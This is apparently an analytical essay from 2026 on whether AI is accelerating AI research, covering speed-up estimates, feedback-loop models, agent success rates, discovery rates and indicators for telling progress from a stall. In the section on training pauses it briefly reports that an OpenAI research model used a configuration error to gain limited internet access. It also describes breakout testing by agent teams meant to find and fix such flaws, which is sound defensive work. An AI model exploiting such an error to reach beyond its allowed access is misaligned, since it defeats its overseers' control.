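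Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to living ten days for every day that passes outside, with everything from reading to meetings going ten times as fast. She doesn't mean that each researcher now has the output of a team of ten.

#### How firm is the figure?

The calculation magnifies any error in its starting point. The following table applies it to METR's central estimate and to the two ends of its range, counting only the 80 percent of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI:

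| Anthropic's overall speed-up | Speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Speed-up in labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times | 1.8 to 2.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4.3 to 6 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 3.4 to 4.2 times | 12 to 18 times |

The overall speed-up varies by a factor of 2.3, but the labor speed-up varies by a factor of nearly 10. Under METR's range, AI could therefore be making researchers anywhere from 2 to 18 times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

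The formula also assumes that extra labor can substitute for compute without limit. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments to run, working faster can at most double the pace, unless AI also helps them get by with fewer experiments. If they still need as many experiments, faster work alone couldn't explain algorithms improving 2.5 times as fast.

Direct evidence about the labor speed-up is poor. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. This is close to Cotra's figure of 10, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the whole company.

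Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone would have more than doubled researchers' effective output under all his economic models. This is Kwa's own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

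Other reported gains are much lower. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR saw reasons to think even this was too high. Respondents put the multiple at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the kind of fourfold speed-up Cotra describes very unlikely. That post was about Mythos, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models, so Cotra could still be right about October. But her inference also gives anyone who finds a labor speed-up of 4 to 10 times implausible a reason to doubt that AI has doubled Anthropic's progress.

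### Could money or catching up explain it?

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that spending explains much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because a lab can also spend money on more experiments, more staff and better data. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only a minority of that went to the final training runs of released models.

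With more experiment compute, Cotra's formula requires a smaller labor speed-up. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, labor multiplied by experiment compute has to be 6.25 times its old trend. Labor then has to be only 3.1 times as fast if experiment compute is twice its trend, and 1.6 times as fast if it is four times its trend. Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, so the company could probably afford much more experiment compute.

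METR saw Anthropic's figures and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. That judgment is some evidence for AI's role, but as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. To test the spending explanation, outsiders would need to know how fast experiment compute, staff and data purchases grew before and after October 2025.

Catching up is another possible explanation. A lab that starts behind can improve faster than its rivals by adopting methods they have already discovered. Suppose the frontier advances by 14 points a year and a lab starts 6 points behind. If the lab catches up within a year, it gains 20 points, about 1.4 times the frontier's rate, even though the field as a whole has not sped up.

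Catching up could explain all of the 1.9 only if Anthropic had started nearly 13 points behind, which is 11 months of progress at the frontier's pace. That seems like too much for a company that was already releasing frontier models in 2025. But catching up could explain a good part of the difference between Anthropic's 1.9 and the 1.4 for all developers together. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for this difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

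The public record fits the more cautious estimates better. Epoch's public index has kept rising 14 points a year, with no sign of a doubling in late 2025. Unreleased models could account for part of the difference, since the public index leaves them out. If so, the index should rise faster as Anthropic releases them. If it keeps rising 14 points a year through 2027, catching up will look like a better explanation than a general acceleration.

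### Does the feedback sustain itself?

AI can speed up AI research without setting off a runaway process. Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound very quickly, and her subtitle describes superintelligence within a year as the "naive extrapolation". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues show why it might not.

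A self-sustaining acceleration is one that AI systems can keep going without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute. Anthropic's training compute kept growing during the period METR studied, so a doubled pace is not by itself evidence that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

Their basic model contains two feedback loops. Existing methods affect how easily researchers find new ones, and better methods also produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, *C* the capability of AI, and *N* the flow of new improvements. The acceleration sustains itself if

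(effect of *A* on *N*) + (effect of *A* on *C*) × (effect of *C* on *N*) > 1

For example, raising *A* by 1 percent might directly add 0.4 percent to the flow of improvements and also raise capability by 0.5 percent. If each percent of capability adds 0.8 percent to the flow, the total increase in the flow is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 percent. That is less than 1 percent, so progress slows down unless someone adds more people or compute.

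The total has a large effect on the future path. Suppose a lab takes 12 months to make its methods ten times as efficient. With outside inputs held constant, the next three tenfold improvements would take this long:

| Total | Second tenfold gain | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 months | 30 months | 48 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 7.6 months | 4.8 months | 3 months |

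With a total of 1.2, the time each gain takes shrinks so quickly that any number of gains would take less than three years altogether. Efficiency would become infinite within that time, which is impossible, so the total must eventually fall below 1. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible causes, including shortages of data or compute and parts of the research that only people can do well. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress at Anthropic within 12 months, but it changed its view several times as it learned more and isn't confident in that conclusion.

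#### Is the threshold near?

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the ECI makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate, based on gains reported by engineers, is about 9 percent per point since the launch of coding agents. They conclude that the feedback isn't currently strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

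They published in September, before METR's assessment, but even Cotra's figure wouldn't necessarily put Anthropic over the threshold. At 15 percent per point, productivity takes between 16 and 17 points to grow tenfold. The best public ECI score rose by about 22 points between March 2025, soon after coding agents came into use, and September 2026. A tenfold gain over 22 points is 11 percent per point. So AI could have made Anthropic's researchers ten times as fast without the process being able to sustain itself.

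But an average over 18 months can hide a recent increase. Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity doubled within a few months, between Claude Mythos 5 and the latest internal model. At 15 percent per point, productivity doubles in about five points. If the employees' estimates were accurate and the internal model was less than five points better than Mythos 5, the feedback had crossed the threshold. The polls are too unreliable to establish that, but careful measurements of the gains in productivity and in points could.

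Money provides another feedback loop. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces more capable AI. This loop could keep progress accelerating even if the research loop were too weak to do so alone, but it depends on customers finding the models more useful each year.

The research loop does not require this. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research and show up in its benchmarks, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI could become much better at finding faster training methods, and use them to become better still, while improving slowly at running a business or treating patients. Progress on the tasks that METR measured at Anthropic could then keep accelerating without progress toward AGI accelerating as much.

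## Do the gains appear in real work?

Real work is messier than most benchmark tasks, so a model can improve a lot on tests without becoming much more useful. Evidence from inside AI companies, science and ordinary businesses shows much clearer gains in some kinds of work than in others.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's researchers use AI agents throughout the day, and *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 6, 2026) reports how often the agents succeed. The company grouped tasks by the time a person would probably need and had an AI classifier judge the results, counting only tasks whose real outcome the classifier could establish. Leaving out the uncertain cases matters if there are many. If 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent.

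These figures count a task as a success even if a person stepped in, as happened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. On the same day, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), from November 18, gives estimated success rates for agents working on their own:

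| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for inference (running a finished model). The Russian news site ixbt.com, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports success rates of 72 percent for answering technical questions and 29 percent for building environments to train and test models.

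Google released a similar chart with its model Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the two companies' data to estimate that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

Naam compares these figures with estimates based on benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with roughly every five-point increase on Epoch's ECI, so a newer model's ECI score roughly predicts its horizon. The predicted horizons are about 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as Naam's figure, and about 6 hours for Google, 41 times as long as his figure. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. Google's chart covers only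 one period, so it can't show a rate of growth.

#### Fast growth at 50 percent, slow growth at 80

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check of the claim about growth. Suppose the tasks in each group have the group's middle length on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 for the longer. METR's logistic curve, drawn through those two points, gives these horizons:

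| Implied time horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the ixbt.com article. At five points per doubling of the 80% horizon, the horizon should have grown 3.8-fold between March and October. It grew by about a third, so Naam seems to be right that the length of task OpenAI can rely on its models to complete has increased slowly.

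The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the average pace METR measured between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The agents became much better at long tasks they used to fail, but still failed fairly often at short ones. This improvement helps most when answers are easy to check, because a researcher can discard the failures, and much less when every result needs careful review.

The 80% values are the weaker part of this calculation because they extrapolate the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the two groups. They also agree with Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since he adjusted his figure and these values are unadjusted.

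### What could make real progress look slow?

METR timed skilled people who were often new to the material. Naam notes that an expert in the field might finish up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates of human time assume such an expert, a task that METR would call nine hours long might count as less than one hour at OpenAI. A tenfold difference would shrink Naam's gaps from 33 and 41 to 3.3 and 4.1. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would close those smaller gaps in six or seven months.

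At 50 percent success, METR's horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, or 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes that OpenAI's data imply. The expert's advantage could explain nearly all of this gap, since a tenfold advantage would reduce it to a factor of 1.8. But ten is the top of the range, so the true correction is probably smaller.

A fixed correction can't explain slow growth, because if experts are always ten times as fast, a horizon that doubles in METR's units also doubles in theirs. The correction would have to be larger for longer tasks. For example, an expert might do a 30-minute task in 10 minutes but a 10-hour task in one hour, because knowing the code saves more time on a big job. The horizon would then grow 20-fold in METR's units but only sixfold in expert time. Checking this would require timing experts and newcomers on the same tasks.

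#### Changes in what people delegate

Progress can also look slow if researchers give models harder tasks as the models improve. Sorting tasks by length doesn't prevent this, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose agents succeed at 40 percent of routine tasks and 10 percent of unfamiliar ones, and 80 percent of requests are routine. The overall success rate is 34 percent. A better model succeeds at 60 percent of routine tasks and 25 percent of unfamiliar ones, but now only 40 percent of requests are routine, so the overall rate is 39 percent. The overall rate rises by only five points, even though success rates rise by 20 points on routine tasks and 15 on unfamiliar ones.

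OpenAI reports that its researchers now delegate higher-level tasks more often. But it also reports notable growth between January and August in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work at which agents succeed most often. Such a shift can raise the overall success rate without any improvement in the model. For example, if a lab went from 20 percent monitoring and 80 percent inference code to 60 percent monitoring and 40 percent inference code, its success rate would rise from 36 to 57 percent.

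OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate to the models, Infobae reports. Changes in the mix of tasks could have hidden progress or exaggerated it, and the published figures don't show which effect was larger. OpenAI could measure the effect by giving each new model the same set of old requests.

#### Requests that nobody could fulfil

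Some requests fail because the person left out something essential or asked for the impossible. If 15% of requests are like this, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon will look much shorter than it should. As with experts' speed, a constant share of bad requests lowers the horizon without changing its growth rate, so progress would look slower than it is only if that share were rising.

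It would also be wrong to excuse every failure of this kind, since a good colleague asks what an unclear request means or works it out. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of its November post, seems to be weak at this, and a benchmark with perfect instructions can't detect that weakness. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to understand what the user wanted, and he reports mostly negative feedback from users.

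Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that even an 80% horizon overstates what an agent can reliably do at work. It is weaker evidence that progress has slowed, because his argument for slow growth depends on the 80% level and on a mix of tasks that kept changing.

#### What the researchers would give up

OpenAI also asked staff what they would trade to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. A team of ten that would rather lose four people than its agents must expect six people with agents to do at least as much as ten without them. That implies each person does about 1.7 times as much with agents, well below the four to nine times that Cotra inferred for Anthropic. People answer hypothetical questions carelessly, so neither number is firm, but the survey doesn't suggest that the agents are useless outside benchmarks.

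The agents contribute less to ideas. The researchers credited people with nearly all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on pretraining the newer model said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's agent Codex, and one credited it with key insights.

### Have discoveries sped up?

Discoveries are a more direct test of whether AI is adding to what people know. In METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries around January 2026. They found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of security flaws, some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear acceleration in algorithms. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and the researchers warn that mistakes probably remain.

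#### Security flaws

The rise is easiest to see in individual software projects. The last column below counts only flaws that showed some sign of AI involvement. The rates are extrapolated from each project's pace so far in 2026.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | AI-marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times | 46% |
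| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The new flaws aren't all trivial. In cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, the share rated low in severity fell from 7 of 9 to 22 of 36. But 12 of the 15 AI-marked flaws were rated low, compared with 10 of the other 21. Attackers have exploited relatively few of the additional flaws so far. The security company VulnCheck counted 45 percent more disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more that attackers were known to have exploited. Exploitation can lag discovery by months or years, so that gap may close.

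More spending could explain some of the increase. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview for finding and fixing flaws, and companies may have paid for additional conventional searches out of fear. The figures show that AI-assisted discovery works on a large scale, but they don't measure how many more flaws searchers now find per hour or dollar.

#### Mathematics

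The number of papers is a poor measure of mathematical progress. Combinatorics submissions to a large preprint archive rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. But *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers on the same archive didn't contain more theorems, figures or tables than before, and that authors had become more productive mainly by joining larger teams.

Lists of open problems are better evidence, because mathematicians chose the problems in advance. From 2019 to 2025, they resolved 13 problems on Ben Green's list, or just under two a year. In the next eight months, three more were at least partly solved, two of them with AI's help. At the old rate, chance would produce three or more in eight months about one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence of an acceleration. Solutions to the much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős have also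 increased, but their dates are unreliable, and an unexplained rise had already begun in 2024.

Individual results since then are much more impressive. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two. The first concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that points called nontrivial zeros all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for about 42 percent of the zeros. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had raised the figure to more than 66 percent. People condensed and reviewed the argument, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, confirmed it. An independent proof by another method later reached the same figure.

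In September, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had spent 88 hours proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Lean checked this proof too, but independent review was incomplete in late September. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but people have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claimed result. The proof does not settle the better-known version of the problem, in which no outside force acts.

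OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same model on October 6 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI cautions that results without them could contain errors. Even a correct proof may add little to what mathematicians already knew, so it is too early to count the manuscripts as 722 discoveries.

The largest and least settled claim is that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz makes this claim in *AI #196*, a newsletter from late November, and writes that Anthropic has since shortened the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A commentator's newsletter is weak evidence for such a claim. But if mathematicians confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, it will be very hard to maintain that AI's gains in mathematics are confined to tests.

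#### Algorithms

Algorithms matter most for whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR examined seven long-running records of algorithmic progress and found no clear change. Stockfish, a chess program, has kept gaining around 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware. A commercial program for solving planning problems became 13 percent faster in 2022 but only 0.6 percent faster in 2025. An AI system holds the record for the fastest training of a small image classifier. It cut the time from 2.59 seconds by about 23 percent, but people had made improvements of that size before.

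METR calls this "somewhat of a puzzle" because researchers reported in January that they had beaten the best known results on five optimization problems with a simple model and very little computing. AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. They may also have spent more on finding security flaws, or models may be worse at this kind of discovery.

The companies have disclosed a few gains, not all of them large. Google's AlphaEvolve, for example, found a way to cut a Gemini model's training time by 1 percent. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as the lowest of the earlier estimates implies, ordinary progress produces a gain of that size in about three days. A lab would need a steady supply of such gains to change its overall pace, and it's unclear from the public record whether any lab has one.

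### Can agents complete a research project?

Proving a stated theorem is only part of research. Someone also has to choose the question, decide which experiments would answer it, and recognize when the answer is wrong or uninteresting.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Narayanan, whose group did the work, says the results show limitations in creativity and judgment, although he thinks researchers could overcome them in the near future.

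Gusev and Bernal Neira, two researchers at Purdue University, had a better experience in a different field. They gave groups of agents a topic, the relevant papers and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the work they had checked.

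These results are compatible. Kirgis and colleagues asked whether agents had done what experts wanted with a particular question, whereas Gusev and Bernal Neira let agents work on whatever they could make progress on within a broad topic. The second task is easier because an agent can drop a line of work that isn't succeeding. Two rejected projects are too few to calculate a meaningful failure rate. The Purdue researchers estimate that reviewing all their agents' output would take months, so they don't yet know how much of it is correct or new.

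That backlog limits how much science can gain from faster production. In a survey of 637 scientists that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 46 percent of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Narayanan argues that science as a whole has slowed by most measures even though individual researchers have become more productive, and he expects AI to make this worse if everyone relies on similar models and their ideas converge.

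### Programmers, freelancers and profits

Programmers have adopted AI more heavily than people in any other occupation. In a study by He and colleagues, 802 developers submitted pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) at 2.09 times their baseline rate. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads.

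If activity rises by the full 180 percent and releases by 30 percent, each release contains a little over twice as much coding as before. The additional code might make each release better, in which case counting releases understates the gain. It might also be rework, failed attempts and features nobody needed. The download figures fit the second explanation better, though a program can improve for its users without being downloaded more. Narayanan concludes that companies ship software moderately faster now that AI writes most of their code, but that the benefit to users remains unclear.

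Work that passes a test may also fall short of what a project will accept. In a March 2026 study summarized in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR points out that agents might do better with feedback, which human programmers normally get, so the finding is a reason to discount the score but not to conclude that agents could never produce an acceptable fix.

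The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary commercial work. It consists of 240 projects from freelancers in fields such as design, architecture and video, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5 percent of the projects. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 41.3 percent. That is very fast progress on work that software can't easily grade, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that only mathematics and programming are improving. But each project comes with a complete brief and all the necessary files, and the agent never has to handle a client's changes to the brief.

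#### Weak models or slow adoption?

The gains are much less visible in company profits. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88 percent of respondents said their organization regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 39 percent reported any effect on its operating profit. Most of those put the effect at less than 5 percent. The survey predates nearly all the models discussed in this section, so it is weak evidence of what the newest ones could do for a business.

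When businesses gain little from AI, the models may be failing at most of the tasks they are given, or people may be giving them few tasks. Suppose one company gives AI 10 percent of its tasks and the AI succeeds at 80 percent of them, while another gives it 32 percent and the AI succeeds at 25 percent. AI completes 8 percent of the tasks at both companies, but the first could gain a lot by using AI more widely, while the second needs a better model. Telling these cases apart requires data on how many tasks people attempted with AI as well as how many it completed.

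Slow adoption can't explain much of the failure rate at OpenAI, where the median researcher's daily use of agents in October was worth $2,400 at list prices. When an agent there fails to write inference code, the likely causes are the model, its tools or an unclear request. At most other companies, both these problems and slow adoption remain possible explanations.

Profits are a poor test of capability even where adoption is complete. If every firm in an industry uses the same tool to halve the cost of a service, competition may force them to cut prices, and customers will get most of the benefit. The gain would appear in productivity and price data but might not appear in profits.

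Slow adoption also makes business results an unreliable sign of whether AI research is still progressing. Firms that have barely started to reorganize around today's models could keep finding new uses for them for years, so their results might improve even if the models stopped improving.

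## Which observations would tell the three states apart?

An observation can separate two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Companies have nearly as much reason to announce breakthroughs when their research isn't going well as when it is, so outsiders can learn very little from an announcement.

Bayes' rule says how much an observation should change someone's mind. In its odds form, it multiplies the odds someone gave beforehand by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the observation is under one explanation than under the other:

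odds of stall to progress afterwards = odds beforehand × P(observation | stall) / P(observation | progress)

If nobody breaks a public record on any major benchmark for a year, that is evidence of a stall. The chance of this might be 0.6 if research has stalled and 0.1 if it is progressing (both numbers are invented). The chance is below 1 even in a stall because luck, or training on similar questions, can produce a record without real improvement. The likelihood ratio is 6, so someone who started at even odds should now put the odds at 6 to 1 in favor of a stall. Someone who started at 10 to 1 in favor of progress should still favor progress, at 10 to 6.

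At the beginning of 2026, people could reasonably start from very different odds. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that progress before 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

Companies may also keep their best models to themselves. If research is progressing and there is a one in three chance that they do this all year, the chance of a quiet year is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.1, or 0.4. If research has stalled, the chance stays at 0.6, because companies have nothing better to hold back. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 1.5, so a quiet year moves even odds only to 1.5 to 1 in favor of a stall.

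Watching more public benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, because a company that withholds a model keeps it off all of them. If three quiet benchmarks were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 6 × 6 × 6, or 216 to 1. But if there is a one in three chance that a model is being withheld, the chance that all three stay quiet despite progress is at least 1/3, so the ratio can't exceed 3 to 1. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals instead of relying on one definitive measure. This works best when the signals have different weaknesses.

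A year without new records is even less useful for telling a stall from a regression, because a record score can't go down. If every new model were worse than the last, the old record would stand. Detecting a regression requires a measure that can go down, such as the scores of old and new models retested together.

It also helps to decide what a result would mean before seeing it. METR (2025) tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) how much AI progress would accelerate if each of several hypothetical results came true. Eighteen people are too few to represent expert opinion, but the method makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result later.

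### Pauses and unreleased models

A company can choose to stop setting public records. For example, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026.

In the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic paused some riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry attributed these pauses to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of four AI companies asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI if necessary.

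OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. That pause also ended, on October 1, according to OpenAI, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

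Anthropic's latest pause is still in force. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Amodei isn't satisfied with progress on safety. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's researchers will have to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop future ones.

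The training pauses alone are too short to look like a stall. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress adds 1.6 points on Epoch's ECI, about the same as the uncertainty in a single model's score. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a six-week delay leaves them 23 percent lower than they would have been, which is well within METR's margin of error. The pause in releases could matter more if it lasts, because the public indexes cover only models that outsiders can test.

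One company's pause also leaves its rivals free to set records. Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a year without a record would require most of them to hold back together. A mechanism like the one the letter proposes could lead them to do so.

#### Telling a pause from a stall

In a pause, unlike a stall, people are doing less of the work, so outsiders need to know about effort as well as results to distinguish them. OpenAI reported in November that the time its staff spent on safety and alignment rose 77 percent from January to September, partly because existing researchers moved there from other work. If moves like this leave fewer people working on capabilities, gains could slow because of the smaller effort rather than a lack of ideas.

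*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked for a deliberate slowdown and predicted that "progress will still seem fast." The ECI would rise by 7 points a year instead of 14 if the companies agreed to halve the pace, or if research had become twice as hard, so the index couldn't show which had happened.

A company whose new model had disappointed might also claim to be pausing for safety. This seems unlikely in Anthropic's case, because METR had examined the company's internal data a month before the announcement and concluded that its progress had sped up. The announcement alone would have been poor evidence of sincerity, since investors didn't obviously punish Anthropic for it. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, though possibly for other reasons.

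Companies can reduce uncertainty about unreleased models by reporting how well those models perform internally. OpenAI thinks AI labs should have to publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up their research. Its own success rates on research tasks are more useful indicators than its usage figures. The median researcher's daily use of agents, measured at list prices, rose 62 percent between September and October, but people may use an agent more because it has improved, because they have got used to it, or because it needs more attempts.

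### What each state predicts

The table below applies the same reasoning to the tests from earlier sections. The last column gives a rough judgment of the likelihood ratio between the states, where weak means below about 2, moderate means between 2 and 10, and strong means above 10.

| Indicator | Progress | Stall | Regression | Main confounder | How well it discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
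| Best public ECI score over a year | Rises about 14 points | Barely moves | Record stands, newer models score lower | Unreleased models | Moderate |
| METR's time horizon | Keeps doubling | Levels off on tasks long enough to measure it | Shorter for newer models | Too few long tasks | Moderate, better over two years |
| Old and new models on fresh questions in the same harness | New model clearly wins | They tie | Old model wins | Training on similar tasks | Strong for the ability tested |
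| The same real work requests for every new model | Success rate rises | Success rate stays flat | Success rate falls | Requests may not be typical | Strong for that kind of work |
| Outside review of a company's internal models | Gains continue | No gains despite steady effort | Newer models are worse | Redacted evidence | Strong if the evidence is public |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Falls | Stays the same | Rises | Small models learn from large ones' answers | Moderate, for efficiency only |
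| Twin models trained with and without recent web text | No widening gap | No widening gap | Gap widens each generation | Data filtering | Strong for model collapse, useless for a stall |
| Revenue and spending | Rise | Can keep rising | Can keep rising | Wider use of existing models | Weak |
| "Capability rises but AGI comes no nearer": abilities that AI lacks, such as learning over months | Missing abilities improve | They stay near zero while other scores rise | They decline, or researchers abandon them | Nobody has a complete list of what AGI requires | Moderate, and most other capability measures can't test the claim |

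The last row needs its own test because people who make that claim already expect most scores to rise. If the ECI gains another 14 points, both they and people who think AGI is getting closer will say they predicted it, so even a gain that large has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A model that kept improving at a job for six months without retraining would be much more likely if the missing abilities were arriving than if they weren't.

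A capability measure can also understate progress if its harness falls further behind those in use elsewhere. One commenter on *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), a post about AGI forecasts, suggested that the agents METR tests probably lag well behind the ones AI companies use internally. That lag would make progress look slower than it was only if it were growing.

### Forecasts and bets made in advance

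A forecast is good evidence about a forecaster's judgment if the forecaster sets its terms beforehand. Sarma and colleagues note that the field still has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities to trust.

Even short-range forecasts can be hard to score. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions its author made that January. By March, the one for METR's 50% time horizon already looked too conservative. The author also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, later decided this was wrong, and then found on a closer look that the outcome was more ambiguous.

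#### The 80% time horizon

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a large panel what they expected the longest 80% time horizon to be by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

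On May 8, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two medians, with more than seven months left in the year. Naam's figure for the same model, about 4 hours, is above all three medians.

To go from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, horizons would have to double about every seven months. The median expert's forecast therefore matched METR's original trend, although horizons had been growing faster than that for some time. The result is good evidence that forecasters underestimated recent progress on software tasks. It doesn't show how much progress AGI still requires, and the same panel's median expert expects AGI in 2050, if it arrives before 2100.

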